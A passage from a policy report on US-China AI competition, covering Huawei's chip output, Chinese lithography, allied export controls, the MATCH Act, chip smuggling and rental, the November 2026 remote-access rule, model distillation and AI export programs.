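The most convincing part of the plan is to connect more chips in one system. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei already sells a system with 384, and its next one will have 8,192. On paper, that one has as much 4-bit computing power as 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. But Huawei can't give so many chips full-speed connections, so distant chips share slower links, and the software has to keep most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how well this works. Connecting more chips also doesn't increase the number Huawei can make.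 Even on generous assumptions, McGuire expected Huawei to build only about 600 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei engineers went to DeepSeek to help train the R2 model on Ascend chips, but they never completed a training run. DeepSeek now runs its models on Ascend chips, however, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, and gave Huawei early access to V4 so that the model and the chips could be tuned to each other. CUDA became good through this kind of use, as customers found bugs and pushed the hardware to its limits.

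Huawei has already beaten one pessimistic forecast. Patel and colleagues were close to Epoch AI on the number of chips that Chinese HBM would support in 2026, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR to use slower memory. That chip mainly handles the first stage of running a model, when the model processes the user's request. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data, so slow memory does less harm. Half of Huawei's chips this year avoid the HBM bottleneck in this way. However, their arithmetic power is only about 1.6% of Nvidia's output, and nothing in the roadmap would close a 25-fold gap by 2030.

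### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, central | 1.5 million chips | Nvidia | Just under 4% |
| McGuire, median | 1 million chips | Nvidia | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive | 2 million chips | Nvidia | 4% |
| IFP | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | All American production | 1% to 2% |

McGuire meant CFR's 4% figure as an upper bound, though people often quote it as CFR's forecast. He based it on twice as many chips as he thought likely. Epoch AI reaches about the same percentage with half a million fewer chips, partly because it expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, while McGuire assumed 6.75 million.

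IFP's estimate, which Feith gave to the Senate, dates from October 2025. It compares Huawei with all American chip companies, including Google, which lowers Huawei's share but explains little of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate. At 2.5 H100s per B300, Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia alone is about 9.2 million B300-equivalents, more than the 6.9 million IFP expected from all American companies. The two estimates differ more over Huawei's output, which Epoch AI puts at about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than double the top of IFP's range. The 950PRs alone account for about 150,000 of these.

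The later estimate is probably the best because it includes chips that Huawei had already begun selling. The sources all agree that Huawei is far behind, but they aren't fully independent. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for its memory forecasts, and an IFP author commented on Epoch AI's study.

### China's own lithography machines

A Chinese EUV machine that works in a factory would be the strongest threat to the tool controls. The Shenzhen prototype is a real step toward one. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* reports that former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines that China bought second-hand. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project say 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The main obstacle is the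 optics. China has struggled to match the precision of those the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

In October 2026, a Shanghai startup called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long, making the machine far too slow for a factory. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks the publicity may be meant to persuade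 the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. China may well produce a few working chips with EUV around 2030, but a machine that runs continuously and makes chips at an acceptable cost is much harder to build. Even an early success would probably not change AI chip production before the early 2030s.

China is closer to making its own DUV lithography machines. The state-backed company Aishengna planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five planned for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year. Chinese companies are doing better with other tools. American Affairs (2026) argues that China's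 ascendancy in chipmaking equipment has already begun, which may be true of etching and cleaning machines, but a factory also needs lithography to print advanced chips.

### What the allies make and restrict

Washington depends on suppliers in four places, and the restrictions on each have different gaps.

| Place | What it supplies | Main restriction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines (ASML), machines that bond stacked chips (Besi) | No EUV or most advanced DUV for China | Older DUV machines and their upkeep; bonding machines |
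| Japan | Etching and deposition (Tokyo Electron), wafer thinning (DISCO) | National controls on some tools | Rules come months after American ones, or never |
| South Korea | HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung) | American HBM controls since December 2024 | Stockpiles and smuggling through distributors |
| Taiwan | Advanced chips (TSMC) | No chips for Huawei; checks on other Chinese designers | Front companies; designs just under the limits |

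The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from its own equipment rules and relies on their governments to pass similar ones. Patel and colleagues found that those governments often took six months to adopt matching rules or never did. Meanwhile, Chinese companies placed rush orders with Japanese suppliers, and American suppliers lost the business. Neither country has matching rules on re-exports, so restricted tools can also reach China through third countries. Feith adds that American toolmakers exploit a loophole by shipping from factories abroad.

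Many of the rules apply only to named companies or to factories that make advanced chips, and officials have trouble identifying those factories. Inspectors need Beijing's permission to visit, which can take months, and Chinese security staff escort them. Huali Microelectronics has been preparing a 7-nanometer production line in Shanghai but was not on the US blacklist when the House committee reported in April 2026. By the time governments agree to restrict such a factory, it may already have all the tools it needs.

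Servicing is another gap in the controls. A machine that ASML sold legally can keep a restricted factory running for years if it is regularly maintained. The House committee cites a report that Chinese factories had used second-hand parts and outside engineers to improve older ASML machines enough to keep making 7-nanometer AI chips. Parts also get past the controls. The Swiss company VAT, for example, supplies vacuum components to Western toolmakers and faces no Swiss controls on selling them to Chinese toolmakers.

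The rules also lag behind the technology. Most of the machines for bonding stacked chips, which LogicFolding depends on, can be freely exported to China. Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Controls on bonding machines might limit Huawei more after 2030 than tighter rules on older DUV machines, though Chinese companies are already developing their own bonding machines.

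### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would force the allies to align their export controls with those of the US. On December 8, 2026, the House and Senate added identical versions of the bill to their drafts of the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, according to Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*. A vote could come within days.

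The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. It can claim this power over ASML, for example, because the company makes light sources in San Diego. The bill would require a license to service equipment at Chinese chip factories. Foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years.

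The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised", according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), and his trade minister flew to Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that ASML could lose €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the figure at up to $9 billion. Morningstar also thinks ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere, so the loss may be much smaller. The stronger Dutch objection is the principle that Washington should not set another country's trade policy. The Dutch might cooperate less in future, and the EUV ban has held for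 seven years because they agreed to it.

The bill would probably slow China's AI development more by limiting memory than by limiting processors. SMIC already has enough advanced capacity to make more processors than Huawei can equip with memory, so fewer new DUV machines would hardly reduce Huawei's output at first. CXMT still has to build most of its HBM production capacity, and a delay there would keep Huawei dependent on stockpiles and smuggling for longer. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* reported in the summer that the bill's list of companies to cut off from ASML included CXMT, SMIC and Hua Hong, another chipmaker. The servicing rule could also reduce existing factories' output, but the second-hand trade in parts suggests that China could keep many machines running.

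The 150-day wait repeats the mistake of December 2024, when a one-month wait let Samsung stockpile memory in China. Lithography machines are harder to stockpile quickly, since ASML sold 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025, about 115 for every 150 days, and most of its customers are outside China. Spare parts and smaller tools are much easier to stockpile. If Congress wants the law to have an effect before 2030, it could restrict sales to China during the talks and lift the restrictions for allies that pass matching rules.

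## Smuggled chips, rented data centers and copied model outputs

By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips supply just over half of the compute that Chinese companies use. If the companies lost access to all of these chips, the American advantage in compute would roughly double, and China would fall another three to six months behind, according to the formula that relates compute to delay. Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models, which partly makes up for their shortage of compute.

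The US government has different powers over chip smuggling, overseas chip rental and the copying of model outputs. Smuggling is a crime, so the difficulty is catching smugglers. Renting chips in another country was generally legal until November 2026. Copying a model's outputs usually breaks only the developer's terms of service.

### The scale of smuggling

Large-scale smuggling looks like ordinary trade until the last step. A company in Southeast Asia orders servers, declares that it will use them itself, and then sends them on to China under new labels or false paperwork. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Trade records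 can show who bought a server and where it was delivered, but they seldom show who used it, and Kondi concludes only that the chips "likely" reached Chinese users.

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are imprecise. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025) estimates 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later tried two methods. One starts from a database of public allegations, removes a share for false or exaggerated reports, and adds a share for undetected cases. The other uses journalists' reports of how many vendors sell smuggled chips and how big their deals are. The two results overlap substantially, which is mildly reassuring, but the second method uses parts of Grunewald and Fist's estimate and so isn't a fully independent check on it.

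| Source | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Publicly alleged diversions through 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents | None (a sum of allegations) |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled chips in China's total | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

Prosecutors have proved very little of this in court. In one of the larger cases to end in a guilty plea, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner admitted in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or 1% of ChinaTalk's central estimate. The department announced the case on December 8, 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could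 sell H200s to China.

A much bigger case came in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people, but not Supermicro itself. The indictment describes about $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in Southeast Asia, which allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything that company bought, not of the chips investigators have traced to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. They also say the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors, and that someone used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto them.

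Ending smuggling altogether would add less to China's lag than these sums might suggest. If China lost every smuggled chip in ChinaTalk's central estimate, its compute would fall by 16% and its models would fall behind by roughly another month. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, they would fall behind by another two to four months. Better enforcement can only stop new chips from arriving, but smuggling matters more to that new supply than to China's existing stock. The Institute for Progress projected that smuggling 4% of American output in 2026 would bring China about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than the 167,000 it was expected to make itself.

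### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that its former chief, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Investigators suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

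At the time, American rules generally allowed Megaspeed to keep the chips in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers, but shipping them to China without a license was illegal. The $12 billion covers both possibilities. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, states that Chinese companies and the Chinese military now have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That goes well beyond what the US government had announced in mid-November, when the Commerce and Justice departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

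Their joint statement, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) summarizes, gives a timeline:

- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed.
- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to the company.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspect its sites and interview Alice Huang.
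- Afterward: the Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

Singapore has confirmed an investigation of its own into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

The affair became a political scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. The board reinstated him 11 days later, saying it had heard from senior levels of the US government. He told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive information. Some have alleged that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, but he said he had not thought she was one.

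For export controls, the dispute inside the government matters more than the Megaspeed scandal itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist and that Commerce, which was in charge, had not done it. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump described the dispute as one between officials who wanted to be friendly with China and officials who wanted a "blowup", and called both views acceptable. Investigators had identified Megaspeed two years earlier. By Bessent's and Trump's accounts, Commerce's choice delayed a blacklisting, and more inspectors would not have changed that choice.

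### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. An engineer in Beijing can train a model on a server in Malaysia without moving the server, and the finished model is the engineer's own work. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time was not an export of the computer. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill in 2025 to change this policy, said such rentals gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions.

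There are good arguments for allowing rental. The owner of a rented chip can monitor how the customer uses it and cut off service, whereas a chip in Shenzhen can't be recovered. Rental also brings revenue to companies outside China and gives them a reason to build with American chips. But the customer keeps any model it trains. Cutting off a developer after it has finished a model can only stop the next one, so the power to cut off service is useful only if someone uses it early.

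A second gap concerned chips that Chinese companies bought outright through subsidiaries abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31, stated that such sales had needed a license since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was. Many in the industry had evidently been unsure of this. Quartz (2026) traces the confusion to May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would drop Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The replacement took 18 months. AsiaOne reports that in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used.

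### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. Commerce pointedly noted in its announcement that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It has two main parts.

The first part requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers and chip exporters have to investigate who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a total processing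 performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The limit applies to a single data center or to several that an operator has linked to work as one. ByteDance's roughly 2,000 B200s in Norway, at a TPP of about 36,000 each, would total six times the limit. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

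The second part requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

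Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expects the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting one company would. She is surely right about its reach, but the rule is not a ban, because BIS will consider applications from data centers case by case. The same wording applied to the H200, and BIS approved about a quarter of the H200 chips that companies had asked to sell.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of the biggest renters of foreign chips and one of the world's biggest users of recommender systems. The chips that rank videos can also train a language model. To tell which a customer is doing, a data center operator would have to inspect the customer's work closely, and most customers don't want that.

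The threshold probably restricts training models more than running them. A company that wanted 10,000 H100s could spread them over 14 data centers, each just below the limit, but it couldn't link them for a big training run without exceeding it. Running a finished model is easier to divide among sites, because each group of chips can serve different users. Chinese developers who lost their large foreign clusters might therefore train at home and serve customers from many small sites abroad.

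BIS's power over chips that have already left the United States is less certain. The agency claims that changing how a data center uses these chips requires a license, even if their current owner had no part in the original sale. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about past deployments contestable. The threat to withhold future chips may work better than the legal claim, since few data center operators can risk losing access to Nvidia.

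### What losing rented chips would change

Pilz and Khan's figures allow a worked example. Suppose Chinese companies rent 670,000 B300-equivalents abroad and that these are a third of all the compute they can use. Their total is then about 2 million, and the American total, at 8.1 times as much, is about 16.3 million. If they lose all the rented chips, they have 1.34 million left, and the ratio becomes:

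8.1 / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 12.2

This is slightly higher than the ratio of about 11 that Pilz and Khan get when they count chips by location, because counting by location also lowers the American figure.

| What happens to the rented chips | US advantage | Extra lag, shared algorithms | Extra lag, delayed algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies lose half | 9.7 times | About 1 month | About 1.5 months |
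| They lose all | 12.2 times | About 2 months | About 3 months |
| They lose all, and American companies take them over | 12.6 times | About 2 months | About 3.5 months |

The example assumes that BIS grants no licenses, that nobody evades the rule, and that Chinese companies can't replace the lost chips. The last assumption is the weakest. Some 600,000 H200s, equivalent to about 240,000 B300s, are reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could replace more than a third of the loss by letting them in. The estimate that rented chips make up one-third of the Chinese total looks sound, since ChinaTalk's separate count puts them at 36%.

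The rule may matter more for what Chinese companies had planned to rent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that their remote access to foreign chips would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Blocking that growth would deny them 1.8 million H100-equivalents, four times ChinaTalk's central estimate for all smuggled chips.

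Chinese customers would have had little trouble finding chips to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, about 9 million are available to rent. Many are in the United States, and the new rule may not cover Chinese companies that rent them there, because it regulates exports and transfers abroad.

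### What distillation transfers

In the original version of distillation, the weaker "student" model learns from the probabilities that the stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the words the teacher chose. The student's developer therefore adjusts its model to make those words more likely, by minimizing

−log p(answer | question)

averaged over all the collected pairs of questions and answers, where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer. This carries less information per word, but it works well if the questions are good.

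Distillation is best at transferring skills that show up in the stronger model's answers, such as how to break a programming task into steps, when to call a tool, or how to recover from an error. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work, and use those grades as feedback for reinforcement learning. Distillation doesn't transfer the stronger model's parameters, and a few million answers contain only a small part of that model's general knowledge. The developer still needs a capable base model and the chips to train and run it. The developer also doesn't learn which experiments failed during the stronger model's development, or what that model's makers are working on next.

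In early 2026, American companies described large-scale copying of their models. Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Also in February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning, but didn't publicly blame a particular company.

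These companies have the best evidence, since they can see the accounts, but they also have an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, competes with the companies it accuses and argues that America's task is largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Heavy use of a model doesn't prove distillation, because software companies send millions of requests for ordinary reasons. Anthropic says it identified the campaigns by their repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which are better evidence than volume.

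During peer review of the R1 paper at *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied the strongest version of the charge, that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model was trained on web pages, some of which contained text generated by other AI models. The denial is plausible for R1's main advance, since users of OpenAI's first reasoning models could see only a summary of the reasoning. It doesn't cover what DeepSeek or anyone else did afterward.

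### How much of China's progress is copied

Copying model outputs is cheap compared with its value. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $480,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. Those tokens would be only about 0.2% of the roughly 15 trillion used in a large model's first stage of training, but developers use such answers in later stages, where a few million good examples can greatly change a model's behavior.

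However, the alleged amount of copying doesn't correspond well to the quality of the models. MiniMax allegedly conducted almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot made the best Chinese model of the summer. DeepSeek allegedly conducted very few by comparison. Anthropic may have missed some campaigns, and one developer may have asked better questions than another, but collecting more answers evidently isn't enough to put a company at the top of the Chinese rankings.

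The benchmark results also suggest that distillation plays a limited role. It is only one of several reasons why Chinese models lag by about four months less than the compute formula predicts. It seems reasonable to guess that distillation accounts for one or two of those months, and more for some skills, such as programming. The weak scores of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on secret tests fit the idea that distilled models do best on familiar tasks, but tuning a model to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

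American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation in autumn 2026, which is providing a better test of how much it matters. The Business Times reported that the crackdown contributed to the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which suggests that distillation was more than a minor convenience. But one postponed release can't show whether Z.AI needed the American models' answers to reach a given level or just to reach it sooner.

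Developers can make distillation harder by verifying customers' identities, monitoring for unusual patterns of questions, and hiding their models' reasoning. But honest customers dislike identity checks, and programmers want to see why a model did what it did. Banning accounts one by one also accomplishes little, since Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. And once someone trains an open-weight model on Claude's answers, other developers can distill that model without an Anthropic account.

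The government has few legal tools against any of this. Export controls don't cover a chatbot's answers. The November rule also removed a control on the parameters of advanced AI models when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Those parameters are a more valuable target, because anyone who stole them would have the whole model and wouldn't need to distill it.

### Inspectors, location checks and new laws

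BIS has a small staff for its workload. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026, less than a tenth of the sales described in the Supermicro indictment. In 2025 it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Under the new rule, it must also review additional license applications for five countries and judge whether data centers around the world know who their customers are.

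The alleged dummy servers show how little an occasional inspection may prove. A better method would let the chips report where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

maximum distance ≈ round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in ten milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, and a dummy server can't sign a reply without the chip's key. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since it may come from a nearby chip on a bad network. The method also depends on the key staying secret and on someone investigating when a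 chip stops replying.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install, though smugglers presumably won't install it. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported advanced chips and require sellers to report signs of diversion. The checks would not address rented chips, because those chips are where their owners say they are.

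The Remote Access Security Act, Lawler's bill, would give BIS explicit authority over remote use, so the government wouldn't have to rely on its power over shipments. It would also make the November rule easier to defend if a company challenged it in court. The House has passed the bill. In mid-November 2026 it had not become law, and chip tracking was still among the proposals before the Senate, according to ABC News.

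Neither bill would oblige an administration to use its powers. A separate rule would automatically extend trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but a week before the November rule was released, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group expects Washington to end up somewhere between trading controls away in deals with China and enforcing them robustly. Data centers with Chinese customers have until February 17 to find out which licenses Washington will grant.

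## Partnerships that keep other countries on American technology

The United States is limiting what China can buy while trying to sell its AI technology to almost everyone else. It wants to fill the world's data centers with American chips, cloud services and models before Chinese companies have enough of their own to offer. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht argues for doing this while China is still increasing its production, in the hope that spheres of influence, rather than war, will decide the AI race.

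### How sales to other countries could slow China

Chinese companies that lose foreign customers have less money to invest in chips and research. Their models also get fewer users, so fewer programmers build products on them. And if American technology comes with conditions on who may use it, Chinese developers have fewer places to rent compute.

The evidence that partnerships can slow China's AI development is strongest for chip rental. Losing all the chips they rent abroad would put Chinese developers another two or three months behind. But selling chips abroad only keeps them from Chinese developers if the sales come with conditions, because Chinese companies can rent chips from data centers that don't check their customers.

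Nvidia's foreign sales have probably cost Huawei little revenue so far, because Huawei can't yet meet demand for its chips at home. That may change once it has chips to spare. According to CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, Huawei sells governments packages that combine data centers, cloud services, chips, training and maintenance, and has built relationships in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East. A country may accept a weaker chip if it comes in an affordable package from a company that already knows its telephone network. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) therefore recommended using controls on chipmaking tools to limit China's exports of such packages. For now, the restrictions protect American exports from competition more than those exports strengthen the restrictions.

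The link through users is the weakest, because American chips can run Chinese models.

### The exports program and Pax Silica

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Consortia of companies offer "full-stack" packages that include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Commerce had 78 applications by the June 30, 2026, deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times as many as officials had expected, and *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that they worried about having too few staff.

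Commerce named the first 33 consortia in mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then it had replaced "AI" in the program's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the packages. Companies whose packages are chosen get faster export reviews, diplomatic help and priority referrals for federal financing, which can include loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank. A separate track for single deals, which don't have to cover the full stack, opened for applications on November 30.

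These packages are offers that may not lead to sales, and some of the sales might have happened without the program. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) made this criticism in June, pointing out that the first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally that already had American suppliers. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen in November, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

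A Just Security article recommends that the Commerce Department publish a list of priority countries and ask each company what is blocking its deal. That would help, but the deals that need government support would still be the ones most likely to lack a lasting business case, and the countries where China is a serious competitor would still be those whose governments most want to buy from both the US and China.

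Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries, works on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *美国务院：美国启动加快AI产品供应的计划* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The State Department plans to spend $50 million on a system that certifies where AI-related goods come from, so that the goods can move faster between members. The department will test it with Panama's ports and customs service. The system could make American supply chains more secure, but it would do little by itself to slow China.

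A country can belong to Pax Silica and still be considered a diversion risk. Singapore is a member, but it is also one of the five countries for which the November rule requires chip licenses for that reason.

### Where companies can build data centers

The most detailed study of where this computing power could go is by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They modeled the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, with the same Nvidia chips and the same revenue per chip. They estimated its value to the owner by adding up 12 years of cash flows and an estimate of what the business would be worth afterward. In simplified form:

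value = Σ (C_t / 1.06^t) + 8 × E / 1.06^T

C_t is the cash flow in year t, E is average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, and T is the year the 12 years of operation end. Dividing by powers of 1.06 gives later money less weight, because investors could earn about 6% a year after inflation elsewhere.

The main finding is that delays cost more than anything else a government can easily influence.

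| Change to a US data center worth about $10 billion | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| It opens a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| States withdraw their usual tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

A year's delay divides every term in the formula by another 1.06, which lowers the total by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%. Carnegie's first figure is about 5.5%, so it mostly reflects the chosen discount rate. It probably understates the cost to an AI developer, because the developer would also train its next models later.

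The UAE ranks first, with a typical project taking about 22 months from approval to first operation. The United States is second at 24 months, followed by Finland, Canada and India. Germany is last at 42 months. For example, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025, the same month the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its own data center program. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission had not yet issued a formal call for proposals.

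Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidizing a profitable industry. One simple remedy is to charge for power requests, since developers sometimes file speculative or duplicate ones. People in the industry say developers drop two-thirds of all data center requests when asked to pay.

Abroad, they propose a loose coalition of democracies. Grid limits and local opposition constrain data center construction in the United States, and many foreign customers need data centers in their own countries. Members would speed up their reviews of each other's investments, develop critical minerals together and get preferential access to chips. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule did something similar with its tiers of countries, but the coalition would be negotiated with allies.

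The model measures investors' returns, not the effect on China. A coalition would increase the American lead in compute only if its data centers ran chips that would otherwise have gone unbuilt or unused. When chips are scarce, a new data center in Finland may just take chips from one in Texas. But the paper gives good reasons to think electricity is becoming the tighter limit in the United States, in which case the Finnish data center may run chips that Texas couldn't have powered.

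*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) makes the CNAS case for exporting more widely. It proposes keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying other partners with enough compute for less demanding work. Egan argues that refusing these partners encourages them to look for suppliers outside American control, while selling to them gives Washington influence over how they use AI. Fedasiuk, at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), favors exporting compute to everyone but China.

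These positions differ mainly in how much they rely on countries that aren't democracies. Egan puts the UAE and Saudi Arabia among six priority partners, provided they accept safeguards. Carnegie would work with the Gulf states but not depend on them, because of their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the danger of war. Brazil, another of Egan's six, is now on the US government's list of high-risk destinations, so even supporters of exports may struggle to agree with Washington on which countries to favor.

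### The Gulf deals and the case of the UAE

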